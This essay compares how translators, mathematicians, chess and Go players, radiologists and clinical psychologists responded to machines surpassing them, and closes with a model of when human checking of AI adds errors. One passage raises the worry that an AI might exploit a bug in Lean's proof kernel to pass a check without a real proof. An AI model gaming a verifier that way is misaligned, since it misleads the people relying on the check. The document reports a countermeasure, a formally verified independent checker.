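Most people who use machine translation cannot check it. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) notes that the technology's users now include the general public and professionals in other fields, many of whom cannot read the original. Post-editors can compare the translation with the original, so human oversight should work relatively well in post-editing. To measure how well post-editors catch errors, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know. They have tested doctors this way by planting wrong suggestions, but most of the evidence on translation comes from comparing finished texts.

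The largest recent comparison suggests that post-editing leaves fewer errors overall but not fewer serious ones. Judges in the 2026 round marked these averages, according to Kanojia and colleagues:

| | All errors per passage | Major errors per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human post-editing | 0.81 | 0.36 |

About 44 percent of the errors in post-edited text were major, compared with 25 percent in translations from scratch. One explanation is that machine drafts leave few grammar or spelling mistakes in post-edited text, while editors miss mistakes of meaning because the sentences around them read well. But the judges did not classify errors by type. They also did not score both kinds of translation on exactly the same passages, so the difference in major errors could be due to the passages.

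Post-edited translations ranked eighth of the 44 entries, below six systems, when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over passages. They ranked second when each document counted equally, which gives much more weight to speech. If the post-editors started from a draft by one of those six systems, their changes made it worse. If they started from a weaker draft, they may have improved it a great deal. The ranking alone does not show whether person and machine did better together than either would have alone.

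The quality of oversight also depends on how often post-editors make unnecessary changes. *LocQE* (2026) compares raw machine translations of English texts into German with human post-edits of them. Annotators preferred the human's version 61 percent of the time and the machine's 14 percent. In their opinion, then, the post-editors helped much more often than they did harm. Some of the 14 percent may be changes that a client required, such as a preferred product term, which an outside judge would have no reason to like. Others may be matters of taste, which makes it hard to say how often a post-editor wrongly overruled the machine.

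AI post-editors have a worse problem with unnecessary changes. Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct 3,277 machine translations, most of which they expected to be sound. With their early instructions, it changed more than 99 percent of them, and adding a list of suspected errors made it lose slightly more of the original details. It also missed obvious errors. A language detector had flagged 154 drafts as in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, and at least 21 were still in the wrong language after editing. With stricter instructions, the model fixed nearly all of these but still changed more than 98 percent of the translations.

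Those wrong-language drafts had reached the post-editor because programs that estimate translation quality had scored them highly. Automatic scores have a similar weakness with names. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations, for example crediting a Vicente Siso painting to Pablo Picasso, and none of the scoring programs they tested reliably detected the changes. A post-editor would spot a draft in Russian immediately, but would have to check the source to notice a wrong name in a smooth sentence.

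A post-edited text may keep the machine's wording even when it has no errors. In the Vonnegut experiment, the post-editors' versions stayed closer to literal solutions, and a result from the 2026 competition is consistent with this. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked post-edited translations best and from-scratch translations only in the middle of the ranking. According to the paper, the judge may have rewarded the extra polish of a revised text, or it may have favoured translations that follow the structure of the source, as post-edited ones tend to, and penalised translators who departed from it.

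Human judges ranked the from-scratch translations first, which makes the second explanation more likely. If it is right, a company that uses an AI judge to check its post-editors would reward them for leaving the machine's sentences unchanged.

### What price and speed do to the check

The way post-editors are paid can push them to correct too little or too much. At a reduced rate per word, every minute spent comparing a plausible sentence with the source lowers the translator's hourly income, which encourages accepting whatever reads well. If the agency pays by the amount changed, a translator who correctly leaves a good draft alone earns less than one who rewrites it. An hourly rate removes both incentives, but the client then has to trust the translator not to work slowly.

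A translator correcting machine output can judge whether a sentence sounds natural by reading it once. Checking its accuracy takes more effort, because the translator must also read the source and work out what it means without letting the draft suggest the answer. A translator in a hurry is likely to skip this second check, which catches errors such as a missing "not" or a wrong name. As machine drafts become more fluent, a quick reading is less likely to reveal such errors.

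This is an inference from how translators work and how agencies pay them. Sakamoto found that translators who did more post-editing considered their pay less fair, but the survey did not measure their mistakes. An experiment could test this by giving translators the same draft with planted errors and varying the pay rate and the deadline.

Less experienced translators may also be doing more of the checking. In the British survey, translators willing to do post-editing tended to have less than ten years' experience, and Farrell found that experienced translators were less likely to accept formal post-editing jobs. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. If the same is true of translators, many of those best able to catch the machine's errors are declining the work.

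Newcomers may also find it harder to get training. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators how AI had affected their willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 who were in a position to supervise, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing, and 7 were more willing.

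## How mathematicians are responding in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians argued about what an AI proof is worth when nobody understands it. Few disputed that AI can prove important theorems, partly because a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable formal language.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Many other open problems had already been resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by a forum writer called djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. AI did more than refute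 false conjectures, which takes only one counterexample. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count doesn't separate the machine's contribution from the human's, and the human's varied a great deal. According to a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while OpenAI got most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence that a machine can surpass mathematicians at proving theorems without expert guidance.

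### How a computer checks a proof nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. He didn't publish a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on his own version. He congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena subtitled "Anthropic has beaten me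 to it".

Lean's kernel guarantees that a statement written in Lean follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement they meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writes "natural numbers" in Lean instead, the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a wrong definition can make a statement trivially true, and Lean will then accept a proof that establishes almost nothing.

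Buzzard published four questions to ask about any such proof. Eight days later Alpöge released his, and within a day volunteers had answered all four, as reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Is the statement right? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
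2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent programs compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Could a bug in Lean have let a false step through? Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

The fourth question had become more pressing during the year. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. He has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He still built a checker, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers ran it on Alpöge's code.

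The first question was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

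People also have to compare the code with the paper it accompanies. About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but by Buzzard's count the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. In such cases, a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would wrongly assume that the main theorem had been checked.

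Mathematicians who accept the Riemann proof are relying on more than trust in Claude, because other people's programs checked its work against a statement that experts had read. They do have to trust those programs, since nobody could repeat the check by hand.

### What the check leaves out

A Lean check establishes that a theorem is true without explaining why. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, a 76,000-line version of the proof appeared. It was less than half a percent of the original's length, but would still fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own computer checks of the proof.

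Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. The guide proves none of the thirteen outright. The computer has verified the whole argument, but a reader of the guide still has to take its central part on trust.

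A readable paper would not automatically close that gap. Torres describes *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examine a result OpenAI announced about the equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The computer's check of the Lean proof therefore doesn't verify the argument people would read.

AI can also find errors in proofs that people write. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months studying the draft. Within hours, readers told Vakil that AI models had helped them find problems in it.

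In October, the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams had shown what people can add to a machine's proof. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026) refuted two assumptions on which researchers had built many other results. One concerned how fast a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could do substantially better. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers that saves about one percent of the steps, before counting any extra overhead, so the result is valuable for its ideas. The other assumption concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

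An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening a proof requires seeing which steps are wasteful and what would still hold without them, which a Lean certificate doesn't show. Their work is closer to teamwork than certifying a finished proof is, because they changed the mathematics.

### Whether understanding was always the goal

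The best-known response to these results came before the Riemann proof. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its result on fluid flow, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their view, "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

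Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of answers will replace this process and destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work.

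Mathematicians valued understanding long before machines overtook them, although critics could call this a convenient redefinition. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that "what we are producing is human understanding". He thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He also recalled proving theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that other mathematicians left the field, although plenty remained to be done. The medallists now fear that AI will have much the same effect.

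Not every mathematician ranked understanding first, though. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) refers to an essay he wrote 25 years ago about a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means to do so. Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, he discovered patterns that later helped him understand polynomials. But he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

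The profession's rewards also favoured solutions. Hong Wang received a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving a famous conjecture with a collaborator, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities judge people by their lists of publications, so it would be strange to blame machines for being good at producing what universities reward.

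The medallists have therefore put one old value above another just as machines caught up with mathematicians on the other. Chess players changed more when they came to prize the contest between people over the quality of the moves. Tao had acknowledged that the matter was unsettled. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he discussed why mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their goals.

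Other mathematicians give different answers to those questions:

- Hales cares most about the reliability of mathematics, which science and civilisation depend on. He held that view before AI could prove much, since he led the long effort to formalise the Kepler conjecture. Formal proof by machine serves his goal directly.
- András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He admits that he fears for his own job, and thinks colleagues confuse that fear with the purpose of research.
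- Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to age badly. He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that the original classification of finite simple groups was too long for any one person to absorb.

Nguyen works for a company that benefits if he is right, but his examples are real. They support his view less well when a proof exists only as code, because a mathematician who uses a theorem they haven't digested can usually find a colleague who understands it, or several who each understand a part.

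Doğan raises a harder problem for the medallists by asking why anyone should assume that AI's strength will stop at proving theorems. If AI learns to explain them equally well, people could still pursue understanding, but they might get it from a machine. Mathematicians would then lose some of their role as the people who explain new ideas to everyone else. Rubinstein's guide, which AI systems helped to write, is an early sign of this, although so far it leaves the hardest part unexplained.

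### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians had already tried to settle the question of credit in June. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. Under the declaration, authors should disclose the tools they used, search for earlier work that an AI failed to cite, and take responsibility for every error. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

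The rule extends an old convention that a named author claims a result and vouches for it. The convention was easier to follow when the author had worked through every step. No human can read 17 million lines to vouch for them, so Alpöge's readers rely on the computer checks. The Leiden Declaration also suggests requiring a human description of the central arguments in a machine's proof, which the Riemann release lacked.

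Some of its other warnings quickly became outdated. It describes the technology as of May 2026 and tells policymakers not to believe the hype about AI's abilities, but by September the medallists took those abilities for granted. The warning about plausible but wrong arguments still applies, since a sign error led to the retraction of three papers from OpenAI's October release. None of the three had Lean code.

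AI companies don't follow the rule on authorship. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. By then, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Disclosure depends on the authors' honesty, and *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes one attempt to encourage it. De Bie went through a week's new papers in two fields, noted which had a statement about AI, and planned to write politely to some of the authors about their duty to report their methods.

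Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both of MIT's mathematics department, expect the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which people build careers on being first and on lists of papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they say they want mathematicians to be valued instead for judgment, vision and the ability to explain. Their redefinition goes further than the medallists', because it would remove both the priority given to solving problems and the rewards for doing so.

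### Testing whether authors understand their papers

Conferences and employers have started to act on similar ideas. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as either of the previous two editions received.

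Until recently, a hard proof was good evidence that its author understood the subject, so the committee did not need to test understanding separately. The rule is a new way to protect the value that mathematicians have long placed on understanding. A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Etingof and Gerovitch recommend talks, discussion and oral examinations. These methods take more time than counting papers and may favour confident speakers, but they test understanding, which a candidate cannot simply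 copy from a machine.

In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems, with computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. About 2,000 people signed an open letter against the event, and about as many applied to take part or to judge. Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together. The students ended up changing the task, and both companies dropped out as sponsors.

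According to Quanta Magazine, teams under the new plan would spend 40 hours looking for new proofs of old results, and some would then have two months to revise and write up their work with mentors. One organiser began collecting proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one from 1963 that fills an entire issue of a journal. These theorems have already been proved, so a team can contribute only by finding a better explanation.

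## What the communities have in common and where they differ

Chess players had decades to work through an argument that mathematicians are now having in a matter of months. In *Lessons from Chess*, Leykekhman (2026) recalls that Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion who also worked on a chess program, expected programs to reach master level by 1975 and was wrong by more than a decade. Leykekhman, a mathematician, writes that his colleagues disagree about the role of AI but agree that nobody expected its recent advances even a year ago.

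| Community | Machine's superiority | First response | Later response | Who has the final say | Jobs and standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beyond dispute | Kasparov's charge of cheating | Teamwork, then deference to the engine's scores | The engine, on which move was best | Bigger audience and more ways to earn a living, but less intellectual prestige |
| Go | Beyond dispute | Shock, then study of the machine's moves | Deference in commentary | The engine, on which move was best | Professionals still compete, with more similar openings |
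| Radiology | Varies by scan and abnormality | "Reading images is only part of the job" | Use as an aid, with both underuse and automation bias | Almost always a doctor | More jobs and higher pay in the United States |
| Translation | Varies by language and text | Objections to the tests, mostly sound | Post-editing and specialisation | The translator on wording, the client on how much checking to buy | Many report less work and less control |
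| Mathematics | Recent, and clearest for proving theorems | Understanding matters more than solving problems | Too early to tell | Proof checkers on correctness, people on what a theorem should state | New rules for papers and hiring, effect on jobs unknown |

The size of the machine's lead doesn't predict how human experts fared. Chess engines are far stronger than any human player, yet Anicker finds that the game now supports more people than before. Translators report losing work, although people still translate better than machines into some languages.

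### Whether the responses come in order

None of the five communities went through denial, redefinition, teamwork and deference in that order. Chess began with denial, but Kasparov proposed playing with computers as partners a year after he accused IBM of cheating, and commentators were deferring to the evaluation bar from 2014. Redefinition came mostly after that, as streaming turned players into entertainers.

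Go players showed little denial after AlphaGo won, and they hardly ever teamed up with machines to choose moves. By the time professionals could run a strong engine at home, it was probably already too good for their help to improve its play.

Radiologists began by redefining their role because they were responding to a forecast, not a defeat. Mathematicians also began by debating the purpose of their work, though the Fields medallists ranked old values more than they proposed new ones. The critics of Microsoft's translation test raised sound objections, even though they seemed to be in denial, and one of them later accepted a result showing parity between machine and human translation. Meanwhile, translation agencies sent out machine drafts for correction while the dispute continued.

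Deference doesn't even require a better machine. In the Cologne mammogram experiment, the suggestions that misled radiologists didn't come from an AI at all.

The same expert can also respond differently to different tasks. Theodora Potretzke of the Mayo Clinic lets a program measure kidneys but interprets the scan herself. It makes more sense to ask how an expert responds on a particular task than which stage a whole profession has reached.

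### Stars, beginners and freelancers

Lee Sedol attributes the widening gap between Go players to the top players' better use of AI, according to *Seoul Shinmun*'s *Lee Sedol, Ten Years after the AlphaGo Match* (2026). Fame also makes being surpassed by AI easier to bear. In August, Lee described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and said there was no need to panic, according to Yeon's *"I Too Lost My Job to AI"* (2026). But he is now a university professor, a fallback most lower-ranked professionals can't count on.

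In chess, some of the gains went to people who were never stars, such as commentators of moderate strength. Anicker also describes a struggle between Chess.com and the international federation, FIDE, which mostly kept the traditional formats. Magnus Carlsen, who is close to Chess.com, stopped defending his classical title after FIDE refused his request for more games and faster time limits.

The effect of age differs between fields. Chess engines give young players an advantage, and both players in the current title match are twenty. Trainee radiologists and new translators may instead be at a disadvantage, because machines can now do the work they used to practise on. Chess students can practise for free, while trainee radiologists need a hospital with scans to read.

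Terms of employment also matter. A salaried translator loses no pay when a machine draft is bad, but a freelancer on a reduced rate per word does lose pay. This may help explain why the European Commission's translators found machine translation more useful than translators at a British company did, though comparing two employers can't establish this. Salaried experts can still have other worries. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital practitioners feared becoming "AI babysitters" whose expertise no longer mattered.

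### Four possible explanations

In chess, people value human participation for its own sake, and skill has clear, widely accepted measures. Anicker warns that other fields may lack these features. He expects humans to keep a central place in activities where people care who is taking part. He expects machines to gain authority more slowly where skill is hard to measure, because experts can stress the machines' weaknesses or redefine the work.

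**Ease of measurement** explains fairly well how long experts dispute a machine's ability. A chess player who doubts an engine can play against it at home. In Go, the handicap roughly measures the gap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the two stones and extra time were meant to give both sides about an equal chance. Translation has no such test, and the argument over whether machines had matched humans lasted for years. In mathematics, volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day. Mathematicians could then no longer dispute the machine's result, but they still redefined what mattered in their field by arguing about whether correctness was the point.

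People **value human participation** in chess and Go, and to some extent in literary translation, where readers may care whose voice they are hearing. This condition doesn't hold in radiology. Anicker observes that patients want an accurate diagnosis and have little reason to care whether they can identify with the diagnostician. Radiologists have prospered anyway, so a profession can survive without this condition, at least while the machine's lead is partial.

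Pure mathematics is hard to compare with the other communities because it is unclear what universities are paying for. Leykekhman expects governments and universities to raise this question very soon, since almost anybody can now produce papers and proofs with AI. He thinks applied mathematicians are safer, because there will always be another hard real-world problem. If universities want theorems, pure mathematicians are in the radiologists' position without the radiologists' legal protection. But universities may instead want people who understand mathematics, whom a machine can't supply by itself. In that case, Leykekhman suggests that teaching should grow as the role of research shrinks.

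**Legal protection** keeps a doctor involved even where doctors are scarce. Nevada has nine radiologists per 100,000 residents, and FOX News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026) describes clinics there that use AI for administrative tasks while doctors keep the final say on diagnosis. The shortage alone would give clinics a reason to let software read more of the scans, so the rules on payment and liability are probably holding them back. Quebec's translators have a protected title, but it doesn't reserve any decisions for them, so it doesn't keep them involved in the same way.

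Tournament rules preserve a role for humans in games, as the law does in radiology. Competition between humans survives where the rules forbid engines. Correspondence chess players are allowed to use engines, and most of their top games end in draws.

**Who pays and sets the terms** best explains working conditions. An agency decides whether a translator starts from a blank page or a machine draft, and sets the rate for each. American radiologists can bargain because employers have thousands of unfilled posts. Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. If such practices came to set the price of a reading, a radiologist's job might begin to resemble a translator's job of correcting machine drafts.

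Radiology and translation make the most useful comparison, because in both fields clients mainly want the result and machines outperform people on only some tasks. Radiologists gained jobs and pay, while many translators lost work. But radiologists are both protected by law and in short supply, so the comparison can't show which matters more. European screening programmes could help to show this if they adopt Vara's software, which is allowed to report some mammograms without a radiologist. If demand for radiologists did not fall there, the shortage would look more important than the law.

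### How clinical psychologists held out

Clinical psychologists faced competition from a much simpler method and resisted it for much longer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgments with formulas as ways of predicting how people will behave or respond to treatment. Such a formula combines the facts about a person by a fixed rule, which may be no more than adding up points.

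Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest comparison they know of between expert judgment and a formal procedure. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

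By 1996, 136 usable studies had compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinician in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64, although the clinicians usually had more information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formula's average advantage at about 10 percent, which is modest compared with a chess engine's lead. Grove and Meehl count the ties for the formula because it usually costs less, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't make it more accurate.

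Psychologists largely carried on as before. The *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) covered 183 American clinical psychologists. When making predictions, 98 percent said they used their own judgment to combine information, and 31 percent used a formula or similar method. Those who used no such method most often said the approach was conceptually misguided. Only 37 percent of the people approached replied, so these figures are rough.

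Grove and Meehl accuse the formula's opponents of "a series of tactical retreats". When opponents are told that clinicians do worse than the formula on average, they answer that some clinicians are better than others. When they are told that even the best clinicians do not beat it, they say that clinicians need feedback, and then that the feedback was the wrong kind. This looks like denial, though Meehl had started the dispute and was not a neutral observer.

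One objection deserves more respect. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Clinicians say that they often know such things about a patient. Grove and Meehl reply that if this were true, clinicians would win more often. For yes-or-no predictions, their argument amounts to this:

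clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = p × (2c − 1)

Here p is the share of cases in which the clinician and the formula disagree, and c is the share of those disagreements in which the clinician is right. If they disagree in 20 percent of cases and the clinician is right in 40 percent of those, the clinician is 4 percentage points less accurate than the formula. To beat the formula, clinicians had to be right in more than half of the disagreements, and they almost never were.

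In studies where the experts and the formula tied, however, overruling the formula can't have done much harm overall. Grove and Meehl also concede that a few justified exceptions may be mixed in with many careless ones, but they knew of no study that had separated the two.

Grove and Meehl suggest several motives for psychologists' resistance, including fear of unemployment and threats to their self-image, but they mainly blame poor scientific training. Chess masters also had livelihoods and self-images to protect, so those motives don't explain why psychologists could keep resisting when chess players couldn't.

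Differences in measurement and payment help explain why chess players and insurers rely on machines or statistics more than psychologists do. A chess player who refuses to study with engines soon loses to rivals who do, and everyone can see the result. A psychologist may never learn whether a prediction was right, and patients have no ranking of psychologists' accuracy to consult. Clients also mostly pay psychologists for time and care, regardless of how accurate their predictions are. Insurance companies, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk. According to Grove and Meehl, insurers follow the statistics when a strong statistical finding conflicts with an examining doctor's recommendation.

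Prediction is also only part of a psychologist's work. A writer for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy argues that therapists make many small decisions each day for which quantitative evidence is too coarse. That is a fair point about therapy sessions, but it doesn't justify ignoring a formula when a court or parole board wants a forecast. Good structured tools do better than unaided judgment in forensic work, but even there, Neal and Grisso (2014) found little information on how standard their use had become.

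### The occupations that are missing

The five communities are famous cases, and all five still exist, as do librarians and clinical psychologists. Andrew Nelson, who studied the librarians, believes they showed how an occupation can redefine itself to keep a role in society, according to the University of Oregon's *Learning to Love the Internet*. But a study of one surviving occupation can't show that redefinition saved it. Telephone operators and the people who did calculations by hand may have made equally good arguments about judgment and personal service.

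The British and Quebec surveys have a similar problem. They questioned current members of translators' associations, so they missed translators who had left the profession, who may well have had the worst experiences. The communities also influenced one another. DeepMind adapted its Go program to play chess, Go broadcasters put engine scores on screen much as chess broadcasters had, and mathematicians now look to chess for lessons. The five communities therefore provide less evidence than five independent experiments would, and they are too few to test four explanations that often predict the same outcome.

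Studying occupations that shrank would show whether their members responded differently from experts whose occupations survived, or responded the same way without success. If they also redefined their skills and worked alongside the machines, then demand, law and the cost of the machines probably matter more to survival than how experts see themselves. These occupations could also show what happened to the knowledge needed to check the machines once few people made a living from that knowledge. A fairer study would choose occupations by the task a machine took over, before looking at how many of their members still had jobs.

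## What these reactions predict about human oversight of stronger AI

Having a person check an AI system's output can make the results worse, though companies and governments often ask for such checks on the assumption that they can only help. An overseer who corrects some of the system's errors will usually overrule some of its correct answers too. As the system improves, it makes fewer errors for the overseer to catch, and more of its answers are correct ones that the overseer could wrongly change.

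### When checking adds errors

Suppose a machine gives wrong answers at rate e. The overseer catches and corrects a share h of those errors, and wrongly overrules a share f of the correct answers. The error rate after the check is:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The errors that the overseer misses make up e(1 − h), and the errors that the overseer introduces make up (1 − e)f. For illustration, take an overseer who catches half of the errors (h = 50%) and overrules one correct answer in 20 (f = 5%):

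| Machine's error rate | Error rate after the check | Share of overrulings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 71% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 1% |

When the machine errs about 9 percent of the time, the check introduces as many errors as it corrects, so the overseer is right in half of the disagreements. Clinical psychologists had to exceed that rate to beat a formula. An overseer who catches half the errors of a machine that errs 1 percent of the time would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about one correct answer in 200 to improve on it.

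Errors often differ in how much harm they do, which a simple count ignores. In 10,000 cases, the overseer of the machine with a 1 percent error rate prevents 50 errors and introduces 495. Ignoring the overseer's wages, the check is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrong override. A missed cancer may well be ten times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan. For a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases, a missed error would have to do about 100 times as much harm as a wrong override.

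In practice, h and f change. A better machine's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which would lower h. As overseers come to trust the machine, they disagree with it less often, so they correct fewer of its errors and spoil fewer of its correct answers, which lowers both h and f. An overseer who approves everything has h and f of zero and does not change the machine's error rate.

### What experiments with human-machine teams found

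The best-known test of whether people improve on machines is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The paper expresses each difference in standard deviations so that it can combine studies that used different scales.

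On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments illustrates the pattern well, because it used the same procedure for different tasks and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each:

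| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. The hotel reviews show how badly people can judge this. The AI was wrong in 27 percent of cases, yet people still made the results worse, so they must have been less than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. The illustration above assumes an overseer who is ten times as likely, which may be too optimistic.

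In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are relevant to human oversight because most of it works this way too. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the average gain was 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

The results varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems were mostly older programs that sort things into categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the figures describe those studies and may not apply to work with current systems. The average loss also disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which may mean that teams were improving.

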